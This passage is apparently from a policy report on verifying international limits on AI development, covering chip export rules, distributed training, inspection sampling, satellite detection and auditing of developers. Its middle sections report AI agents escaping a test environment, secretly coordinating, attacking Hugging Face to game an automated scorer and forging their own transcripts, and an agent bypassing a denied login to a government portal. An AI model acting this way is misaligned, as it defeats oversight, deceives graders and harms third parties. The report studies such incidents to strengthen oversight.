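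Identifying the customer may be even harder. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The evidence of who will receive the finished model is in contracts, ownership records and payments, not in the server room, and may be at the operator's head office or with a reseller in a third country.

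The rule exempts chips that run only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Chips that also generate text, images, software or other content don't qualify. To check that chips qualify, an inspector would have to show that they did nothing else, which is the same problem as ruling out a hidden training run.

BIS has tried to make companies collect this information themselves. Exporters must be able to document customer screening that covers who owns and controls each customer. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the problem before the sale. A data center that later starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold also needs a license, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centers already doing so have until February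 17, 2027 to get one.

This gives a foreign operator a reason to keep better records, but it doesn't give an official the right to inspect them on site. Contracts might partly fill that gap. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to include rights to audit and to suspend service in their agreements. Under such an agreement, an auditor could see more of a customer's business than a visiting official could.

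The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill giving it authority to regulate these services, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a license when a restricted company was the main remote user of a data center. If a court ruled that BIS lacked this authority, companies would have less reason to hand over their customer records.

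Data centers in the United States are outside the rule altogether, since putting chips in one isn't an export.

### Training across several sites

Renting moves a job to another site. A developer can also divide one job among several sites.

In one common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites then combine their changes. If they did this after every ten-second training step, a model with a trillion weights would need a connection of about 1.6 terabits a second. If each site worked alone for 500 steps before combining, the average data rate would fall to about 3.2 gigabits a second, which many data centers could handle. This can make training less efficient, but researchers have made a lot of progress with such methods.

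The largest examples of training across multiple sites come from companies with excellent private networks. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected new AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,000 kilometers apart, so that they could work on the same training jobs.

Training over the ordinary internet is much smaller in scale. In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it had improved through reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world. Reinforcement learning suits this approach because distant computers can make attempts at a task and send back only the results. In March 2026, a project called Templar announced Covenant-72B, which participants had trained over the internet from scratch. It has 72 billion weights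 and learned from about 1.1 trillion word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment, so the run used about

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 5% of the EU's threshold and much less than a leading developer would use, but it shows that strangers can train a fairly large model together without sharing a building.

Dividing a training run among sites could mislead inspectors who look at each site separately. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among five sites in five countries. The inspectors at each site could report a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. To catch this, an agreement would have to apply its limit to the total compute used to train a model, and inspectors would have to pool their records.

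A shared run leaves evidence at every site. Each exchange changes the weights in a way that the site's own training would not, so an inspector who re-ran an interval that included an exchange would ask where the changes came from. If the developer had recorded hashes of the updates it received, she could match them with records at the other sites. But if one of the five sites is in a country that refuses inspectors, she may learn only that the site exists.

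A strict limit on outgoing data would also make joint training very slow, even if the sites exchanged much smaller updates.

### Why covering 70% of capacity doesn't catch 70% of violations

Suppose country B has ten data centers of equal size, and inspectors may visit the same seven every quarter, covering 70% of the country's capacity. Assume they recognize any violation there. If a developer chooses its site without considering inspections, the inspectors have a 70% chance of catching a forbidden run. If the developer knows which seven sites they visit, it will use one of the other three, and their chance falls to zero.

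Inspectors can recover most of this by making their visits unpredictable. If they may enter any of the ten sites and choose seven at random after each quarter ends, the developer can't know in advance which three they will skip. The inspectors then have a 70% chance of catching a run at one site, provided that the evidence lasts until the visit.

If a developer divides its run among three of the ten sites, random visits are more likely to reach some of it. Inspectors who choose seven sites each quarter will miss all three only once in 120 quarters on average. Dividing the run therefore makes detection more likely if an inspector who sees a third of it can recognize it as part of something larger, but helps the developer if each part looks innocent.

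Inspectors could miss a violation even if they left only a small share of capacity uninspected, since 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If they covered 70% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI had counted, about six million would remain uninspected. To leave fewer than 100,000, they would have to cover more than 99.5%. No single violator could use all the uninspected chips, since most belong to other companies and are busy, but it would need only a small fraction of them.

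### Finding sites that nobody declared

Random selection works only for sites on a list. To find the others, governments can use satellite images, electricity records and intelligence.

Large data centers are fairly easy to recognize from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes signs including very large buildings with pale roofs, rows of backup generators, electrical substations, and cooling towers with big circular fans. A big building with trucks and loading areas but none of this equipment suggests a warehouse. Most of these features are visible when each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground, and images taken months apart show construction progress.

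That analysis focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. Smaller sites may be inside existing buildings or cities, where they might not stand out. Some of the signs are also unreliable, because operators usually put water-cooled chillers indoors and may do the same with substations in hot, dry countries. Satellite images also don't show the number or type of chips inside a site.

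Images are more helpful for checking what an operator has declared. The Federation of American Scientists studied one data center in the United Arab Emirates and another in Tennessee, and found that company announcements didn't always match conditions at the sites. An inspector who knew that half of a declared site was still under construction could ask better questions before she traveled.

Searching a whole country takes much more work than watching a known site. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of Malaysia once would cost about $5 million. Sharper images would cost more, and analysts would have to repeat the search as new sites appeared.

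Searches for hidden data centers would raise many false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are hidden data centers. If analysts correctly flag 80% of the data centers and wrongly flag 1% of the other buildings, they will flag four data centers and about 100 factories and warehouses. Someone then has to visit about 104 buildings or rule most of them out another way. This would be difficult under a treaty that treated each request to visit an undeclared site as an accusation.

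Electricity records could narrow the list of possible sites. A warehouse that draws 20 megawatts day and night is worth a closer look. But the host government or its power companies usually hold those records, and a government hiding a site could withhold or alter them. A site with its own generators may barely appear in them, although the generators' fuel supply and heat might still reveal it. Electricity records are therefore better for finding a site that a company has hidden from its own government than one that the government is helping to hide.

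Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their six layers. They would also search for hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips using the layers that rely on people. A site with 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians, engineers, suppliers and hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware. Any of those people might talk, and the purchases could leave a trail in customs and bank records. Nobody has published an estimate of how often this would work for AI.

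### Is frontier training too big to hide?

Optimists about inspection can reply that this matters little for the most dangerous models. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much power that a developer can't do it at a small site. Inspectors could therefore ignore small sites and concentrate on large ones, which satellites can find.

Whether that's true depends on the size of the run and how long the developer is willing to wait. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their top speed and drawing about one kilowatt each, including cooling.

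| Training run | Chips to finish in 90 days | Power | Chips to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | 79,000 | 79 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the rough lower limit for finding a site that nobody has tried to hide at 10 megawatts. The reply therefore holds up well for a 10^27 FLOP run at a single site, which would be visible even if it took a year. It fails for a 10^25 FLOP run, which stays below 10 megawatts whether it is rushed or takes a year. A 10^26 FLOP run would be visible if rushed but might escape notice if it took a year.

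Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, because the compute behind leading models grows so fast that a developer that spends a year on a secret run may end up well behind its rivals. At the recent rate of growth, a leading run in 2026 would use about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 51,000 H100s and 51 megawatts, a cluster large enough to be fairly conspicuous. So the reply is strongest against a developer that wants to stay at the frontier.

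Inspection is weaker against a developer that only wants to reach a particular level of capability, such as a model that can help design weapons. That developer can wait while the number of chips it needs falls. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100, so the same run needs fewer than half as many chips, and better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level. A cap that inspectors could enforce by satellite this year may be too low to enforce that way in a few years.

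A developer could also divide the work. Five 10-megawatt sites could together do the job of the 51-megawatt site if their connections were good enough. The public demonstrations don't show whether this would work in secret. Companies that train frontier models across sites use large, well-known data centers, while projects that use scattered computers are far from the frontier. A government with several medium-sized sites and its own fiber network would fall in between, and it wouldn't have to publish its results.

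Finally, inspectors can learn little from the size of a training site about where people can use the model afterwards. A developer could train the model at an enormous, fully declared data center and send a copy elsewhere in half an hour. Four ordinary servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run it, and they would draw about 32 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite or a national grid operator to detect.

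## Can inspectors verify how a developer builds and tests its models?

Since four ordinary servers can run a copied model, a foreign inspector might do better to visit the company that made it. If the company finds a dangerous ability before release, it can hold the model back or guard the weights more closely. To check whether the company tested properly for such abilities, the inspector needs access to its files and employees more than to its chips.

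A regulator might care about at least five practices. An official could examine some of the evidence for each remotely, over a network connection.

| Practice | Main evidence | What she could do from home | What a visit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Test records, test code, hash of the tested model | Run her own tests on the model | Questioning the testers, confirming which file they tested |
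| Security of weights | Access logs, staff permissions, results of practice attacks | Read the logs the company sends | Checking doors and cables, trying to get past the controls |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Usage logs, list of model versions | Read the list | Asking employees which models they actually use |
| Containment during testing | Network settings, transcripts, monitoring alerts | Search transcripts | Watching a live test, trying to send data out of it |
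| Reporting of incidents | Internal incident log, alerts, staff messages | Compare reports with victims' records | Hearing of an incident before the company decides to report it |

Safety tests are the easiest of these to check remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, though by agreement with developers and without a statutory right. But Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can confirm a model scored below some limit, someone still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger.

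A model that only employees use is harder to check because it may have no outside connection to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, would have auditors examine a company's internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its released products. An incident in July 2026 supports this wider scope, because the developer never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible.

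### METR's six days at OpenAI

That month, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Hundreds of agents instead got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what such a team can see. Two employees of METR, a research organization that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

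OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behavior, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

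Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a store of software packages that the agents had used to message each other. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

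They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. An inspector who read only the test plan would have expected isolated agents doing a routine exercise.

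#### Were the records complete?

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack.

Three successes in a sample of fifteen are compatible with a true share from about 4% to 48%, but even at 48%, most of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators traced another 100 messages and concluded that the agents in the larger set had written well over 95% of the relevant ones.

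This is a practical test of completeness, and it worked because the messages and the transcripts had to match. It has gaps, since agents also communicated elsewhere and many transcripts lacked short stretches. More seriously, both sets of records came from OpenAI. A company that wanted to hide an agent could have removed the agent's messages along with its transcript, although it would also have had to deal with other agents' replies. Hugging Face's records helped a little, because they independently confirmed when the attack ended.

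#### Records the agents had altered

A developer might forge its records, and some AI agents at OpenAI have forged their own transcripts. They wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so they found ways to appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results.

Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test. In one, an agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL" and wait, but the transcript shows it printing "SPOOFTEST" immediately. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, and an earlier search for deception had missed the technique.

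An inspector therefore can't assume that an honest company's logs are accurate. It helps to keep records where the agents can't edit them. Many agents edited the log files they could find, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different method. The faked results got through because the agents had made their changes before OpenAI recorded the results.

#### Too much to read

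Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of word fragments. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million fragments. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model.

They found it unreliable. It was often biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. They noticed no outright lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. A foreign inspector could reduce this risk by bringing a different model on her own computers, if the company let her connect them to systems that hold its secrets.

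#### Did they need to be there?

Working on the premises probably let the investigators see more than OpenAI would have sent them. OpenAI could have shared the same transcripts over a secure connection, but it might not have been willing to, since it treated some of the material as trade secrets. It allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company contained more than 100.

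Employees also provided two good leads for a wider inquiry. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions. Several employees said the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. METR could not follow up the first lead because it was outside the agreed scope, and May was outside the agreed dates.

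OpenAI investigated its own training process. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and that OpenAI's system sometimes rewarded them for it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check its claims, so the public has only the company's account of the training, which matters most for preventing a repeat.

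### Would an inspector have known sooner?

An inspector with access to OpenAI's alerts could have had two weeks' warning of the Hugging Face attack, which began on July 11. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on June 27, but the run was allowed to continue. By July 4, agents had a permanent account on the package store. OpenAI took the store offline that day, after it failed, and resumed testing on July 7.

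But OpenAI had the same alert, and an inspector might have misjudged it too. She would have been most useful if she could require a written reason for continuing, or stop the test until she had one. After the attack, asking the staff might not have helped, because they didn't yet know that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI worked that out only on July 20, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

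A second incident is a better test of foreign inspection because the victim was a government. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending was denied access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found another way in. It read public and non-public files and wrote to files on the system, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The Australian government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records.

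OpenAI discovered this on August 11, while reviewing old evaluations for unintended behavior. On September 1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention it. The company notified the government on September 10 by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

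Australia waited 84 days, and an Australian inspector at OpenAI could have shortened that wait. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so the inspector would have had to find out herself, perhaps by searching test transcripts for government web addresses. That search is simple if she has the transcripts and thinks to run it. For the other 30 days, she would only have needed the right to read the company's incident log.

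METR's visits show why that right matters. Its investigators were back at OpenAI on August 15 and 16, days after the company found the Medicare access. But the access had happened eight days before the start of the period they could study, and their questions excluded similar incidents, so OpenAI had no obligation under those terms to tell them about it.

An inspector of AI data centers in Australia would probably have learned nothing, since the local evidence was in the portal's own records. The government already had those records, and it has set up a taskforce to find out, among other things, why nobody noticed. Even after OpenAI's message arrived, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five days to tell the country's cyber security center, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office heard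 several days later. A duty to notify a named official within, for example, 72 hours of discovery could have saved most of a month without posting anyone abroad, though it would not have helped with the first 54 days.

### Who appoints the evaluator, and who can silence her?

OpenAI decided whether to admit METR, for how long and, within the agreement, what to redact. METR stated that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

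Critics thought this gave OpenAI too much control. One commenter on the LessWrong forum argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

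The return visits suggest that an invited investigator has some leverage. METR said in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions from the data it had, and OpenAI responded by giving it more time and eventually more data. A company that wants a credible report has a reason to answer the questions behind such caveats so that they can be removed. The investigator has less leverage if the company would prefer no report. American authorities don't have to rely on goodwill. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in August, but a foreign regulator usually can't compel a company in that way.

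#### Promises and laws since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded evaluators from outside organizations. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator would resemble a resident inspector and might have seen the June 27 alert as it happened. But these commitments are voluntary, and a company could remove an evaluator unless a contract or law protected her.

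The White House accord of September 29 has a similar weakness because it is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. An auditor whom a company dismissed or ignored could not sue under it. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

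Illinois has an audit law, which is a firmer basis than a promise because a company can't withdraw from a statute. How much the law adds to the accord depends on who picks the auditor, whether the company can replace one it dislikes, and whether the auditor may report to the state without the company's approval.

A regulator in another country can read whatever an evaluator publishes, but none of these arrangements gives her good reason to rely on it without further checks. She would want to see the unredacted report, ask the evaluator follow-up questions, and know that the evaluator had examined the rule she enforces. The FDA has arranged this in advance with European drug inspectors, and AI regulators could do so by writing a right to share findings into the evaluator's contract. The European Commission can also appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model.

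### Levels of assurance

An audit can range from a week of tests to permanent surveillance, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence to place in a finding. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes this as roughly current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support a treaty.

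The proposal recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI. METR's work at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly on the scale. The investigators saw raw reasoning that most outside testers never see, but their access lasted only six days and covered one incident, and they relied on OpenAI for nearly all their data.

That reliance helps explain why Brundage and colleagues judge that the highest levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. To catch a lying company, an auditor needs evidence from hardware that the company can't secretly alter, rather than records the company controls. The secure chips, network taps and shared data centers that might provide this evidence are unfinished or untested.

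The organizational problem is finding enough qualified people whom the company doesn't control. According to a summary, *Frontier AI auditing* calls for auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, limit their financial dependence on the companies they audit, and observe cooling-off periods. Brundage has suggested that accounting firms, testing firms, or startups could enter the business. His institute, which promotes such audits, was seeking $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $460,000 per person per year, not much more than the value of the computing METR used in six days. A regulator that had to pay for its own analysis would need a large budget.

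### Could a company stage its compliance?

A company that knows inspectors are coming can rehearse its staff and show them its most careful team, much as a drug factory can clean up before a visit. It could also test only the models that inspectors ask about.

Inspectors' best defense is to ask about finished work. Suppose a developer made 40 model versions last year for its own staff to use and skipped the required tests on four. If an inspector picks ten versions at random when she arrives and asks for their test records, she has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. The developer could invent the missing records, but they would have to match the code history, the chips' usage logs and the memories of the people named in them.

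The inspector also needs a complete list of versions, and the company writes that list. If it omits a model that employees used heavily, the compute account should show chip hours that no listed version explains. An inspector who sees only the office can't compare the list with those hours.

A live test is harder to fake. To check containment, the inspector could place a harmless program in the test environment and see whether it can send a message outside. A company might tighten its settings for the inspection, so the inspector should compare them with the saved settings from earlier tests.

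### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, including staff interviews and whistleblower programs. Interviews fail if people can lie without the inspector noticing, and whistleblower programs fail if nobody who knows of a violation reports it.

A violation is much harder to hide when many employees know of it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 64% with 50 such employees and about 10% with five. The 2% figure is invented, and real employees influence one another, so a company could make a report much less likely than this by giving the work to a few loyal people or frightening everyone else.

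Brundage's institute has received donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, which is some evidence that insiders want more scrutiny. He described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried". But they are self-selected and may not represent their colleagues, and donating to a nonprofit is much safer than reporting an employer to a foreign government.

The main objection to relying on whistleblowers abroad is the danger they face. An employee might lose her job or be sued over trade secrets, and if her own government is behind the violation, she might go to prison. A foreign regulator can't promise to protect her from any of this while she lives in the host country. Companies also reasonably object that someone could use a channel for reporting violations to steal their secrets.

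Baker and colleagues propose keeping whistleblowing narrow and private, so that employees can report breaches of the agreement to the verifier without making anything else public. An agreement could also ban retaliation and require the company to tell all its staff about the channel. Inspectors could further protect sources by interviewing many employees alone, including some chosen at random, so that managers can't tell who said what. These protections are probably worth having between friendly countries, but they would be much weaker where the host government wanted to find the source, because it could watch who met the inspectors and question all of them afterwards.

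## How should inspectors be stationed, and what would the host country risk?

A host government may have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out even when it is keeping its promises. An inspector who gets close enough to the machines to recognize a forbidden training run may also learn how the developer trains its models, which chips do military work and where the site's security is weak. She could also copy the model weights if she had half an hour at a computer with access to them.

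### Why arms control is rare

In a 2020 article in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Their argument has four steps:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to build fewer.
2. Each has a reason to cheat, so neither will rely on an agreement it can't monitor.
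3. Monitoring good enough to reveal cheating may also show the other side where and how to attack.
4. If catching a cheat takes more access than the host can safely give, the rivals keep arming, even though both would prefer a deal.

Suppose *c* is the least access that would reveal a violation, and *s* is the most access the host can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

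c ≤ s

At the Votkinsk missile factory, *c* was small because inspectors at the gate could recognize a banned missile without seeing how the plant worked. Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples of a large *c*. It had given up most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because its leaders feared that inspections would help the United States attack them. They had some grounds for this fear, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

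The theory is hard to test because a government that doesn't want a limit can claim that inspections would endanger its security. For AI, the theory's weakest part is probably its assumption that both sides want a deal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that expects to win a race may refuse limits even if inspectors would learn no secrets.

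The temptation to cheat seems real. A site with 100,000 chips can finish a very large training run in a month, so inspectors would need frequent or continuous access, which would raise *c*.

How much the host reveals depends on what inspectors are checking. A chip count reveals a site's location and capacity, but satellites can already see most large sites. Baker points out that nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Re-running part of a training run reveals much more, since it uses the developer's weights, data and code. Checking how well a company guards its weights may be riskier still, because thieves could use the inspectors' list of weak points.

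Weights also differ from missiles because an inspector could leave with a copy. A data center may do military and commercial work on the same chips. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in a 2023 article that arms control is hardest when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is spread widely through both. AI fits that description well. So *c* ≤ *s* may hold for counting chips but fail for checking what they trained, in which case two rivals could agree on a chip count and little else.

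The host should also compare the risk from inspectors with the risk it already faces. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met the third of five security levels set by the research organization RAND, meaning that none could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. If a foreign government can already steal a model over the internet, letting in four of its inspectors adds little danger. As companies improve their defenses, though, using inspectors to steal models becomes more attractive.

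### Protecting the host's secrets

Managed access, which chemical weapons inspectors already accept, could be adapted to AI. In a data center, the operator could switch off screens, cover the network cables and collect the inspectors' phones at the door. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia put covers over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The operator could cover a rack of AI chips in a similar way, leaving an opening for the serial number.

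Covers can also hide cheating. If inspectors can't see the cables, they can't rule out a connection to an undeclared room. If the operator of a site with 20 halls may close two of them for military reasons, it can put the forbidden work in those two. Letting inspectors choose which halls to enter is better. If they pick five of the 20 at random, they have a 25% chance of entering any particular hall. The host still reveals the building's layout and the guards' routine, which could help someone plan an attack.

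Another approach is to use a machine that checks the secret information and outputs only a yes or no. Britain and Norway spent several years developing a device of this kind to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium without revealing anything else about the contents. Researchers have proposed shared data centers for re-running training, which would work on the same principle.

Both countries have to trust the inspection equipment, so both need to examine it. Suppose country A brings 20 identical sensors and country B picks ten at random to take apart. If two of the 20 contain a hidden radio, country B has about a 76% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 50%. Taking sensors apart is less useful for catching a subtle flaw in their shared design, because every sensor has the flaw and it may look like an ordinary mistake.

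Even if engineers develop secure, private ways to inspect chips, governments may dislike having inspectors near sensitive information. Baker notes that governments accepted this in nuclear arms control. But the inspection methods aren't finished, so his argument supports funding the research more than it supports opening a data center to inspectors now.

The two sides can also inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk and Magna. Each side then has a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because it wants the same treatment for its own. But reciprocity doesn't protect either side's secrets, and the country with the better models has more to lose. It also doesn't suit a country like Malaysia, which hosts many advanced chips for foreign customers but may have no comparable sites abroad that it wants to inspect.

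### Where the inspectors should live

Inspectors could live at the site, work from a regional office, fly in from home, or leave instruments in place and come when a reading looks wrong. The table compares these arrangements.

| | Resident at the site | Regional office | Visits from home | Instruments, with inspectors on call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | A day or two | Days to months, depending on visas | Alarm in minutes, people in days |
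| Cost | Very high if used everywhere | Moderate | Low for a few sites | High to install, lower to run |
| Surprise | Can check any rack at any hour | Good | Poor if the host learns of each trip early | Constant watch, but the operator may expect a visit after an alarm |
| Local knowledge | Deep, but about one site | Good on language and local companies | Usually weakest | Plenty of data, little context |
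| Risk of capture by the host | Highest | Moderate | Lowest | Low for staff, but the host may control power and connections |
| Personal safety | Most exposed in a crisis | Depends on where the office is | Exposed only during visits | Fewest people exposed |

These ratings are judgments, since nobody has compared the four arrangements at AI sites. The speed of inspectors' access is the easiest to quantify. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak performance does about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If inspectors take two days to arrive, the site can do 7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. A host can take five days to admit chemical weapons inspectors, and the site could do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. American drug inspectors have usually given foreign factories 12 weeks' notice, in which the site could do 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

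A regional office is close enough for most purposes if its staff can travel at once. Under the Additional Protocol, a country must give IAEA inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. An AI agreement could copy this rule, which would remove much of the advantage of having inspectors live in the country. The office doesn't have to be in the host country. The IAEA runs regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo.

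Local knowledge is harder to replace. A resident inspector learns which technicians answer candidly and what a normal week looks like, but the host can remove that knowledge by rejecting particular inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several inspectors who, according to the IAEA, made up about a third of its most experienced group for the country.

Residents may also grow too close to the people they inspect. An inspector who eats lunch with the operator's staff every day may start accepting their explanations too easily, and a hostile host has years to look for ways to blackmail her. Rotating inspectors every two years reduces these risks but loses some of what they have learned about the site. Pairing a resident with visitors who choose their own samples seems a better safeguard, because the operator would have to deceive both the resident and the visitors.

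The physical danger to inspectors depends mostly on relations between governments. In 2019, Iran briefly stopped an IAEA inspector from leaving the country after saying she had set off an explosives alarm. Legal immunity protects inspectors from arrest only while the host respects it, and it doesn't protect them from bombing, which is why the IAEA pulled its staff out of Iran in 2025. If a crisis forces inspectors to leave, instruments can keep recording, though the host may be able to switch them off or withhold the data.

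For the largest training sites, the strongest arrangement is probably a small resident team at the edge of the building. It would watch the loading bay, the cables and the instruments but would not normally enter the halls where the model weights are. The inspectors would have time to notice changes but little chance to steal anything. A regional office could cover smaller sites with unannounced visits.

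### How many inspectors, and who would take the job?

Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting data centers used for large-scale AI development would involve at most about as much expense and disruption as the nuclear inspections countries already accept. His rough calculation assumed that consumer chips wouldn't offer a way around the rules.

The industry has grown a lot since then. There is no complete public count of large AI data centers, but Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier chips puts a ceiling on the number. Those chips would fill 2,020 sites if each site held exactly 10,000, or about 400 if sites averaged 50,000. By comparison, the IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

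Suppose four inspectors spend a week at each site every quarter, and each inspector can manage 20 weeks a year in the field. For 400 sites, the agency would need

400 × 4 × 4 ÷ 20 = 320 inspectors

That is close to the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021, so Baker's conclusion holds if most chips are in large sites. With 2,020 sites, the agency would need about 1,600 inspectors. The team size and time in the field are guesses. A week is long enough to count chips and look at the instruments, but probably not to re-run much training.

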